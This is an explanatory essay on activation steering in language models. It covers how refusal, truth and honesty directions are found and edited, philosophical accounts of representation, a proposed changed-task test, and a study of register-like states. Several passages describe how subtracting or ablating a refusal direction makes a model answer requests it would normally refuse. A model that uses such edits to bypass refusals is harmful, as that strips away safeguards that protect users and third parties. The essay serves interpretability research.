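# What steering language models along concept directions shows about their concepts of refusal, truth and honesty

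## How steering along a concept direction works

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the more familiar methods of fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), and prompting, which changes the input. Steering changes neither, so whoever applies it can switch it off at once.

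Most steering edits move a model's internal state along a direction that researchers have named, such as "refusal", "truth", "honesty" or "deception". Moving a chat model's state one way along the refusal direction makes it decline harmless requests, and moving it the other way makes it answer requests it would normally decline. The researchers may have found the model's own concept of refusal, or only something that changes its output. Telling these apart requires knowing exactly what the edits do.

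### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The computation passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position, each layer produces a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, called an activation. Researchers treat the activation as a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

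In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers communicate through a running vector, the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out how it develops. At position i it starts as an embedding, a vector that the model learned for the token there. Each layer then makes two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

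xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. A vector added at layer 15 therefore remains part of the input to every later layer, unless one of those layers adds an opposite vector that cancels it.

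### Concepts as directions

Steering is usually motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. If so, adding a vector along that direction should change the output in a way that a person can name. Word embeddings gave an early hint of this, since the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since some models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because finding one nonlinear feature doesn't rule out linear ones. Lee and colleagues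 conclude that the hypothesis becomes testable only for a specific feature, model, location and dataset. Directions also drift across layers and are rarely at exact right angles to one another, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, but steering often works even when a direction fits the concept only partly.

The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means. Researchers assemble a set A of prompts that involve the concept and a set B of prompts that do not. They run the model on both, record the activation h(x) at the same layer and token position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

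r = (1/|A|) Σ h(x) over A − (1/|B|) Σ h(x) over B

Arditi and colleagues point out that the direction and the length of r are both informative. The direction is the line along which the two averages differ, and the length is the distance between them. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector v, which keeps only the direction.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share on average and leaves everything else in r, including unintended differences. If the harmful prompts in a dataset also tend to be longer, or more often begin with a verb, some of that can end up in the vector, which is still called "harmfulness" after the contrast the researchers intended. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that even where a concept has a direction, an estimate from a limited set of contrasting examples may contain other factors that occur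 alongside it.

### Reading a direction and writing to it

A probe reads activations without changing them. It is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, trained to predict some property of the input. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to detect black and white stones from its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the same kind of probe was trained to detect "my stone" and "your stone" instead, so the first probes had missed information that the activations contained.

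A good probe shows that a property is linearly readable at some point in the network, but not that later layers use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and observe that writing on the linear representation hypothesis often conflates the two. To test whether a representation is used, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes.

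The best vector for reading a concept can also differ from the vector the model uses to write it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model adds (1, 0) to the stream for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The probe (1, −1) detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). Likewise, (0, 1) is a perfect probe for "happy". Adding the "cat" probe to the activation as a steering vector raises the "cat" reading by 2, but it also lowers the "happy" reading by 1.

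### Addition, ablation and clamping

Addition is the most common edit. With h for the activation, v for the unit vector and α for a strength that the researcher picks:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α shifts activations in the opposite direction. Every activation gets the same shift, regardless of its existing component along the direction. Arditi and colleagues add the full difference-in-means vector at all token positions, but only at the layer where they computed it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) also add the vector at the prompt tokens, and at each new token as the model generates its reply.

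Ablation removes a component:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The product v · h measures how far the activation h extends along v, and subtracting that multiple of v from h leaves no component along v. Arditi and colleagues repeat this subtraction at every layer and token position, before and after the MLP step, so that no layer can add the component back for later layers to use.

Clamping requires a different source of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with a direction dₖ of length one and an activation strength fₖ(h) that can be zero but never negative:

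h = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + e

Here b is a constant vector and e is the error, the part of h that the dictionary doesn't capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the active features, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers name the features after training, from the texts that activate them, rather than choosing the concepts in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

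To clamp feature k, Templeton and colleagues replace fₖ(h) with a fixed value c, leave the other features and the error term unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. They do this at every token position and for every input. Since only one term of the sum changes, the whole procedure comes down to

h′ = h + (c − fₖ(h))dₖ

which is addition with a strength that adjusts to the input. The unit for c is the highest activation that the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values from −10 to 10, and they usually had to leave the observed range before anything interesting happened. They suspect that this is because related features normally rise together, while clamping moves one alone. At around 100 times the maximum the model tends to fall apart, for instance by repeating one token endlessly.

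### A two-dimensional example

In a simplified example, a model's activations have only two numbers. The average activation is (3, 1) on prompts the model refuses and (1, 1) on prompts it answers. The difference in means, found by subtracting the second average from the first, is r = (2, 0), which has length 2 and unit vector v = (1, 0). A new prompt produces the activation (1.5, 2), whose first coordinate is closer to the average for answered prompts than to the average for refused ones.

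| Edit | Calculation for the first coordinate | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 units along v | 1.5 + 2 | (3.5, 2) |
| Ablate v | 1.5 − 1.5 | (0, 2) |
| Set the component to 5 | 1.5 − 1.5 + 5 | (5, 2) |

None of the three edits changes the second coordinate. Addition moves the first coordinate slightly past 3, the average for refused prompts. If the prompt had started at 3, the same edit would have moved it to 5.

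Ablation does more than delete refusal. It sets the component along r to 0, but the answered prompts average 1, so it overshoots them by half the distance between the two averages. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object to ablation because it assumes, without justification, that the zero point of activation space means "concept absent". Their corrected edit removes the component, puts back the value typical of answered prompts, and then adds a chosen multiple α of r. In the example, α = 0 gives (1, 2) and α = 1 gives (3, 2).

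The correction can matter a great deal. On one recurrent network, a non-transformer design, plain ablation reduced the output to strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected edit at α = 0 produced fluent text. Matching the averages was not quite enough for full control. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, Marshall and colleagues got the most consistent results at about α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. In the example, those settings put the first coordinate at 0 and 4, outside the range between the averages, 1 and 3.

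Setting the component to 5 moves it as far beyond the refused average as that average is from the answered one. The gap between the averages gives a rough scale for an edit, because it shows how large a change real inputs produce. Clamping is similar to setting a component, but it adds the difference between the target value and the autoencoder's reading of the feature. If that reading were 1.5, clamping to 5 would add 3.5 and end at (5, 2). If the autoencoder had instead learned to read values below 2 as 0, the clamp would add the full 5 and end at (6.5, 2).

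### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Researchers often call a direction necessary for a behaviour if ablating the direction removes the behaviour, and sufficient if adding the direction produces the behaviour on prompts that would not normally bring it out. Arditi and colleagues describe their refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are weaker claims here than in logic. A direction is called necessary for a behaviour if removing its component from the activations stopped the behaviour on the tested prompts. The behaviour may have stopped because that component was missing, or because the edit produced activations that the later layers cannot handle. A model that outputs gibberish has also stopped refusing, so counting refusals is not enough to tell which happened. A direction is called sufficient if adding it at the tested strength produced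 the behaviour. That result also depends on everything else the model computed from the prompt, and on the rest of the network to turn the changed activations into text.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two toy circuits. In the first, component C produces the behaviour only when A and B are both active, so switching off A stops the behaviour, but switching on A alone doesn't produce it. In the second, C needs only one of the two, so switching on A is enough, but switching it off changes nothing if B is still active. Trained models also contain such backups. The paper cites a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. A direction can therefore contribute to a behaviour even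 when ablating it has little effect.

Activation patching is closely related to steering. For example, an experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation copied into the same place, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so any change must come from the difference between the two landmarks. The inserted activation is also one that the model computed for a real input. A steering vector, by contrast, is commonly an average over many prompts or an entry from a learned dictionary. The researcher chooses its strength and often adds it at every token.

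*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes patching along a single direction, which copies only the component along v and keeps the rest of the receiving activation. In the two-dimensional model, suppose a refused prompt has the activation (3.4, 0.5) and the receiving activation is (1.5, 2). Copying the whole activation gives (3.4, 0.5), while copying only the component along v gives (3.4, 2). This is the "set the component" edit again, but the value comes from an actual run, whereas the 5 in the earlier example was arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues combine steering and patching. They compare a steered and an unsteered run on identical text, and patch activations between them to find which parts of the network pass the steering effect along.

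None of this explains why steering works, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) say in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that the precise reason is unclear. They propose that a steering vector changes how probable the model takes a concept to be before it has seen any evidence, while examples in the prompt supply the evidence. Across five sets of test questions, their equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual answer probabilities at 0.98. But "belief" is a quantity in that equation, and the close fit does not show what it corresponds to inside the network. Ostermann and colleagues warn more generally that changing a model's behaviour does not mean that one has captured the reasoning behind it. It therefore remains open what a model's refusals under a "refusal" vector show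 about its concepts.

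## What it takes for a model to use a concept

The claim that a model has a concept of refusal can be read in three ways. On the weakest reading, the model's activations carry information about refusal, so a probe can use them to predict which prompts the model will refuse. On a stronger reading, a state that represents refusal guides the model's processing, and later layers respond to that state in ways that fit its meaning. On the strongest reading, the model has the concept as a person does. A person with the concept can recognize a refusal in a letter, expect one from a bank, or wonder whether one was fair. Claims about truth and honesty can be read in the same three ways, and good evidence for a weaker reading may give little support to a stronger one.

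### Harding's criteria and what an edit can satisfy

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued about when an internal state represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many of them accept and turns them into experiments on language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets these criteria:

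- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. The list includes misrepresentation because representations should help explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

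The test for information is a probe that does well on new inputs. It relies on mutual information, which measures how far knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot fall below H(Z | h), so an expected error below H(Z) guarantees that the activations carry information about the property. Successful steering adds almost no evidence that they do. Adding a vector that makes the word "Sorry" more likely can produce refusals even if the activations of real prompts never differ along that vector. The evidence comes from an earlier step, when researchers find that two sets of prompts have different average activations and check the difference on fresh prompts.

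Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information and checking whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". The edit has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain while barely changing the answers of probes for other properties. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If the edit removes the information that the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50–50. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", its output may also be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the result isn't evidence that the edited state held that information.

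Ablating a steering direction resembles this test, but it often pushes the model's activations toward one side of the concept instead of removing the information. In the two-dimensional example above, a simple probe would use the first coordinate and put its boundary at 2, halfway between the two averages. Ablation sets that coordinate to 0, far into the "answered" side, where the probe is more confident than it would be near the boundary. Removing the information would require setting the coordinate to 2, which should make the model waver between refusing and answering.

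Harding uses a separate term, "modify", for an edit that moves probe readings towards a chosen label and leaves other properties alone. Steering by addition is meant to do the same. Such edits can test rival explanations of a model's behaviour, because the explanations predict different changes in the output and in probe readings at later layers. A steering result can therefore count as evidence that the model uses a concept, but only if the researchers check what else the edit changed and the output changes in a way that the concept predicts and its rivals do not. The refusal rate should fall if steering weakens a concept of refusal, but it would also fall if steering weakened a habit of apologising.

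A test for misrepresentation has to start from a mistake the model makes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, changes nothing else, and checks whether BERT now rates the sentence as more acceptable. Adding a refusal vector to a harmless request instead starts from a good response and makes it worse. Saying that the vector makes the model misrepresent the request as harmful assumes that the direction represents harm, which is the point in dispute.

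### Maps, tasks and levels of use

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps much of Harding's account but objects to two parts of it. Yetman argues that a state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman treats these conditions as together sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary.

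Someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk is using the map but not the information in it. Similarly, a steering vector could change a model's output in a way that has nothing to do with the information the model's internal state carries.

Yetman's more important objection is that Harding's criteria make a state a representation relative to only one task. Having a map of Toronto should explain how a person gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre and also between any other two points in the city. A representation that exists only relative to the first journey can't explain the others. Harding ties the criteria to a task partly to avoid the dispute over whether a model's symbols mean anything apart from human interpretation. That is reasonable for a study of one component on one benchmark, but calling a direction the model's "honesty" makes a claim about many tasks,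 and Yetman's standard suits such claims better.

Yetman gives an example of evidence across conditions. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT language model sixty examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers scrambled the pairs. When they instead rotated the whole colour space, which gave each code a new name but preserved the relations between the colours, the model scored 36%. A memorised list of codes and names would not have helped after the rotation. A steering study that tests only one kind of output has no comparable check.

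The other objection is to the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman argues that correct representation does not by itself explain success, nor incorrect representation failure. A walker with an accurate map gets lost if he lines it up with the compass backwards. A driver who stays on the highways does fine with a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. Both examples count against the idea that errors in a representation alone explain errors in behaviour. They count less against the idea that a representation must be capable of error, since the driver's map is still a map of Toronto and still wrong. Harding also grants that an incorrect representation usually, but not always, makes performance worse. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets the criterion aside as redundant for deciding when an internal state counts as a belief, and instead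 uses four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A refusal direction might carry the message "this request is harmful", or it might work as a command to refuse. Asking whether it can be false helps separate the two, because the message can be false but the command can only fail to be carried out. Yetman similarly separates states that are supposed to fit the world from states that are supposed to make the world fit them, and limits the account to the first kind. Labeling a direction "refusal" doesn't establish which kind the researchers have found.

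Some of the disagreement comes from different fields using the word "representation" for different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort these uses into three levels:

| Level | What counts as a representation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that depends statistically on something | Heart rate represents excitement |
| 2. Usable | A state whose information is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that the system could use, or both | Brain activity from which a linear decoder can read the kind of object in view |
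| 3. Used | A state that has a causal role in what the system does | Brain activity that leads someone to reach out and pet a cat |

How useful information is depends partly on its format. The retina's signals, for example, contain the information needed to identify an object, but a linear decoder can't extract it until later stages of the visual system have processed it. Usefulness also depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for the way through, unless the rat could climb out.

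Information alone cannot account for error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the visual image will reach to the wrong side, yet their visual system carries as much information about the scene as before. To say that it misrepresents the scene, we have to consider what the person is trying to do or how the rest of the brain decodes the signal. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits different research questions. A linear probe can support a claim that information is usable. Steering is meant to show that the model actually uses the information, but it can do so only if its effect depends on the information in the model's state.

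### How could meaning make a difference?

Even a carefully controlled edit may not show that a vector's meaning affects what the model does. The edit changes the vector, not its meaning, and the later layers would multiply and add the same numbers in the same way whatever they meant. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this older problem with a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. She may be singing words, but "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). Similarly, a steering vector might cause refusals without its meaning playing any part.

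Stephen Stich argued from a similar thought about human minds that a scientific psychology should do without the everyday notion of content. If the mind is a kind of computer, its states interact because of their form, much as symbols do in a formal calculation. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011) restates an argument that imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of Stich on a distant planet. When Stich says "Eisenhower played golf", he expresses a belief about Eisenhower, but his double uses the same words to express a belief about some other statesman. Their brains are in the same state, so if psychology may appeal only to what the two have in common, it can't appeal to what their beliefs are about.

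Jerry Fodor accepted that computation works on form but wanted to keep meaning in psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, he argued that formal processes implement mental ones. A desire for water makes someone go to the sink through a formal state that implements the desire. Well-designed formal rules make these states change in ways that fit their meanings, just as the rules of logic lead from true premises to true conclusions. The article also describes the worry that meaning might accompany the computation without affecting what happens next. In the same way, a moving car's shadow follows a regular path, but its position at one moment does not cause its position at the next.

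Dretske's own answer was to separate what makes a behaviour happen at a given moment from why the system is built so that a particular state produces that behaviour. Falling temperature makes a thermostat switch on the heating, but an engineer connected the metal strip to the switch because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. In a creature that learns, learning makes an internal state cause a behaviour because of what the state indicates, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that thing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that carrying information is factive for Dretske, so a state cannot carry the information that a request is harmful if the request is harmless. But a state with the function of indicating harm can fail at that function, which makes misrepresentation possible.

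If this is right, the content of a refusal direction could matter even though only numbers determine the output. Training would have strengthened the link between a certain state and refusal because that state indicated harmful requests. Steering can show that the link exists, since an edit triggers a refusal, but it doesn't show why the link formed. Training might have built the same link because the state indicated alarming words, or because it led to phrases that human raters liked. To find out, researchers would have to study training itself, for example by changing the data so that the state no longer coincides with harmful requests and checking whether the link still forms.

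In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, which Landau and Keren (2026) retell in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy behaves like him but has no history of evolution or learning, so theories that ground content in history imply that its states are at first about nothing. If chance produced an exact copy of a trained model's weights, the copy would likewise respond to every edit as the original does. No steering experiment could tell the two apart, so steering cannot confirm that content depends on history.

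### Content from causal role

A different answer looks for content in what a state does now. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, say two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the relation within one pair (same or different) is also the relation within the other. A simple algorithm for the task has three steps:

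1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes match, and otherwise to 0.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the faces have the same expression, and otherwise to 0.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and otherwise "no".

B₂ represents sameness of expression because, in this procedure, its value depends on the faces and the final comparison relies on that value being correct. Suppose that both faces are smiling, so that B₂ is 1, and an experimenter forces it to 0. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" if the shapes match, and from "no" to "yes" if they differ. The same edit can therefore change the answer in either direction, which a general push towards "no" could not do.

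A neural network implements the algorithm if researchers can match parts of its activations to the algorithm's variables so that edits to either have corresponding effects. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an edit to the network. The map ω turns i into an edit to the algorithm, and τ turns the network's state into values for the algorithm's variables. Editing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the edit and then running the algorithm. In a network trained on the matching task, earlier work by Geiger and others found such a match only after rotating the activation space, because the variables did not line up with individual neurons. Given such a match, the part of the network that plays B₂'s role inherits B₂'s content.

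On this view, a state has its content because of the differences it makes in different circumstances, so meaning doesn't need a causal force of its own. Editing the state is a direct way to find out what those differences are. The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already mean something. It is also unlikely to persuade a sceptic like Stich, who holds that even a state's formal properties consist in how it interacts with other states. He could accept all of these experiments and still call B₂ a piece of syntax. Whether he would be right to call it that makes little difference to predicting what a steered model will do.

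A more practical difficulty is that we are free to choose the translation. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and others that, under a few mild assumptions and with no limit on the translation, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. They accept the result and conclude that implementation in this minimal sense is not enough for a good explanation, which should also predict behaviour in new cases. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces but fails when arrows pointing up and down replace the faces, whatever played the role of B₂ represented, at best, sameness within a narrow range of pictures.

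Researchers who steer a model also risk explaining away bad results. Harding suggests that if an edit harms the output on an input where the property could not matter, it probably disturbed something else and was not the intended edit. This diagnosis is often sensible, but researchers can misuse it to protect a theory from any contrary result. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this in the opening dialogue of *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, where Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on one of two quantities. Whenever his results disagree with her prediction, she tells him that he must have performed the wrong intervention, and when they finally agree, she declares her theory confirmed. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule every causal model that fits the data from before the intervention also passes the experiment,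 so no result could refute it. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand what a correct edit is, and by checking the edit with probes before they look at the output.

### Refusing and having a concept of refusal

A state can guide processing without amounting to a concept. Harding's account covers representations in parts of a system, not the thoughts of a thinker, and Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations amount to concepts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans set a stricter requirement, which later writers call the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is kind must also be able to think that Anna is kind and that Ben is tall. On this view, having the concept of kindness means being able to apply it to anyone one can think about.

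A model that had the concept of refusal in this sense could apply it to a bank that turns down a loan, a horse that stops at a fence and its own last reply. It could recognise a polite evasion as a refusal and judge one refusal ruder than another. A disposition to refuse requires none of these abilities, just as a vending machine can reliably reject foreign coins without having a concept of rejection. A model trained to answer every request might also still sort other models' transcripts into refusals and answers without a mistake. When ablating a direction stops a model from refusing, this is evidence about its disposition. The direction belongs to a concept only if it also matters when the model is discussing refusal, and even then a single direction would be only part of what the generality constraint requires.

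Truth presents a different ambiguity, an example of what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren explain it with a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is never mistaken.

A supposed truth direction has the same problem if researchers find it by comparing sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France", because the true sentence is also the one people write more often. To separate truth from what people commonly say, researchers need sentences that are false but common, such as "Bats are blind", and sentences that are true but rarely written, such as "Three times 4,817 is 14,451". A state that tracks truth should group the multiplication sentence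 with the Paris sentence, while a state that tracks common sayings should group the bats sentence with the Paris sentence instead. This test, too, shows only what information the state carries, not whether the model uses it.

### The changed-task test

The experiment with shapes and faces suggests a way to test whether a model uses a concept. In a changed-task test, researchers find a direction and choose its strength on one task, then apply the same edit during a second task in which the same concept calls for a different output. If later layers use the edited state as the concept requires, the output should change to fit the second task. If the edit only makes the first task's output more likely, the model should produce more of that output or show no relevant change.

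Two hypothetical models refuse exactly the same requests in a researchers' test set. The first estimates how harmful a request is and refuses if the estimate is high. In the second, alarming words in the prompt trigger a bias towards apology phrases. Once it has written "I'm sorry", it continues with a refusal, because that is how such replies usually continued in its training data. The second model can also judge danger when asked, but it uses a separate state that plays no part in its refusals. The models' refusals match because the harmful requests in the test set are also the ones with alarming words.

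The researchers compute a difference-in-means direction for each model. In the first model, this direction shifts the estimate of harm, and in the second, it shifts the bias towards apologies. Adding its direction makes each model refuse to explain how to prune a rose bush, and subtracting it makes each model explain how to break into a neighbour's house. By the usual standards, each direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

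In the second task, the models help compile a list of dangerous requests. They should reply "Listed" if a request is dangerous and "Sorry, not listed" if it is safe. Without steering, both models do this correctly.

| Task | Request | Edit | Model that estimates harm | Model biased towards apologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse | Rose bush | Add direction | Refuses | Refuses |
| Answer or refuse | Break-in | Subtract direction | Answers | Answers |
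| Compile the list | Rose bush | Add direction | "Listed" | "Sorry, not listed" |
| Compile the list | Break-in | Subtract direction | "Sorry, not listed" | "Listed" |

The listing task distinguishes the models because the reply for a safe verdict is the one that begins with an apology. In the first model, adding the direction raises the estimate of harm, and under these instructions a high estimate leads to "Listed". In the second, adding the direction only makes "Sorry" more likely, and the reply already began with that word. If the two replies had been "Sorry, this is dangerous" and "Safe", both models would have begun with "Sorry" after the direction was added, and the test could have missed the difference.

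The design also requires both models to perform the second task well without steering, because otherwise a failure under steering means little. The researchers should not adjust the direction or its strength after seeing results on that task, for the reason Omar's experiment illustrates. They should also ask questions about the same request that are unrelated to harm, such as whether it concerns plants. If the steered model gets those wrong too, steering has disturbed more than the model's estimate of harm.

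If a model passes, a state that the edit changes plays a suitable role in at least two tasks, although other directions might have worked as well. The state might still represent either harm or something close to it, such as "I am not allowed to answer this". Further tasks can distinguish these. For example, if a travel company has told its assistant not to discuss hotels, a question about hotels is forbidden but harmless. Researchers can ask the steered assistant whether the question is dangerous and, separately, whether its instructions allow an answer. If the edit changes only the reply about permission, "harm" was the wrong label for the state.

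A model can fail the test and still use the concept. The apology-biased model fails, but it can judge danger well using a state that the edit didn't change. A model may also fail because the edit comes too late in the network, after the model has turned its estimate of harm into a choice of words. The same model might pass with an edit at an earlier layer, so researchers should try several layers before they conclude that a direction only affects the choice of words.

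## A case in which later computation uses the edited state

A changed-task test works best when researchers have a rule for exactly what an edited state should lead to. Refusal and truth have no such rule, so *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task built to have one. The researchers trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited a model's internal record of the state and checked whether the next move started from the edited value. An established steering method changed answers about as well as this edit did, but looked quite different inside the model.

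### The task

The task has eight states and four moves, called Q, W, T and Z. One version has the same structure as moving a square card on a table. Q turns the card 90 degrees clockwise, W turns it 90 degrees anticlockwise, and T and Z each flip it over.

Each state has a visible part and a hidden bit. For the card, the visible part records whether the number of quarter turns so far is odd and whether the number of flips is odd. A model can work this out by counting the moves, regardless of their order. The two counts leave two possible positions, half a turn apart, and the hidden bit distinguishes them. The hidden bit depends on the order of the moves, because a quarter turn followed by a flip leaves the card half a turn away from where a flip followed by a quarter turn would leave it.

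The card's moves form what mathematicians call the dihedral group of order eight. Shih and colleagues also used a second group, the quaternions, which has the same visible part but a different rule for the hidden bit. Two T moves cancel out for the card but change the hidden bit in the quaternions. A result that holds for both groups is unlikely to depend on one group's rule.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model from Alibaba. For each version, the researchers fine-tuned it on 11,346 examples with one to six moves. The prompt gives a starting state and the full list of moves. Before giving the final state, the model writes a trace, which records the state after every move. For comparison, they trained one copy on the same sequences with only the final states as targets, and left another copy without fine-tuning.

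### One edit and its consequence

Suppose the card starts at (00, 0), where the first two digits are the visible part and the last is the hidden bit. The first move is Q, so the model writes (10, 0). At the token for the hidden bit, the researchers now change the layer-12 activation to resemble the one for (10, 1), the position half a turn away. The text still says 0. What the model should write next depends on which state it computes from and on the next move:

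| State the model computes from | Next state after Q | Next state after W |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), as written | (00, 1) | (00, 0) |
| (10, 1), as edited | (00, 0) | (00, 1) |

The same edit should change the next hidden bit from 1 to 0 if the next move is Q, and from 0 to 1 if it is W. A general push towards either digit would produce the wrong bit in one of these cases.

The edit itself is a difference in means:

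h′ = h + Π(μ(10, 1) − μ(10, 0))

Here μ is the average activation at this token for a given state, and Π keeps only the part that lies in a subspace of at most 16 dimensions in which the two values of the hidden bit differ. The edit is therefore no larger than the average difference between two states that the model visits. The researchers estimated the averages and the subspace on separate examples. The edit needed only one of the 3,584 available dimensions in the quaternion version and two in the card version.

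### What the edit did

Shih and colleagues measured how often the model's next hidden bit matched the result of applying the move to the edited state. The two matched on 80% of held-out items in the quaternion version and 91% in the card version. With edits in random subspaces of the same dimension, or in the part of activation space outside the chosen subspace, they matched about 2% of the time. An edit with no effect scores near zero rather than 50%, because flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it after the move too. A model that ignores the edit therefore gives the wrong bit unless it makes a mistake.

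The researchers also tested whether the edit simply favours a particular answer. They kept the edited state fixed and swapped the upcoming move for one that should lead to the opposite bit. The model gave the bit that the supplied move should lead to more often than the other bit, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the card version. Since there are only two possible bits, it followed the supplied move about 79% and 84% of the time.

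The edit might also carry the next answer with it. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so by the time the model writes one state, its activation there could already contain the next. To test this, the researchers inserted an activation from a real run in which the model was in the edited state but the following move led to a different bit. The model followed the current prompt's move on 80% of items in the quaternion version and 90% in the card version, and followed the other run's continuation on the rest. Because the activation came from a single real run, the effect also doesn't depend on averaging over many prompts.

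Together these results are good evidence that the later layers use the edited state as an input to a calculation, combining it with the move according to the rule. Shih and colleagues call the edited subspace a register, after the small stores in a processor that hold a value for the next operation to read.

Blocking attention links partly showed how later layers use the edited state. In the quaternion version, blocking a single link at layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the position where the model predicts the next one, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Restoring the link brought the effect back, and blocking a matched link from the visible part made almost no difference. The card version had no such bottleneck. Its strongest link accounted for only 24% of the effect, and a fixed set of four links accounted for 69% on average.

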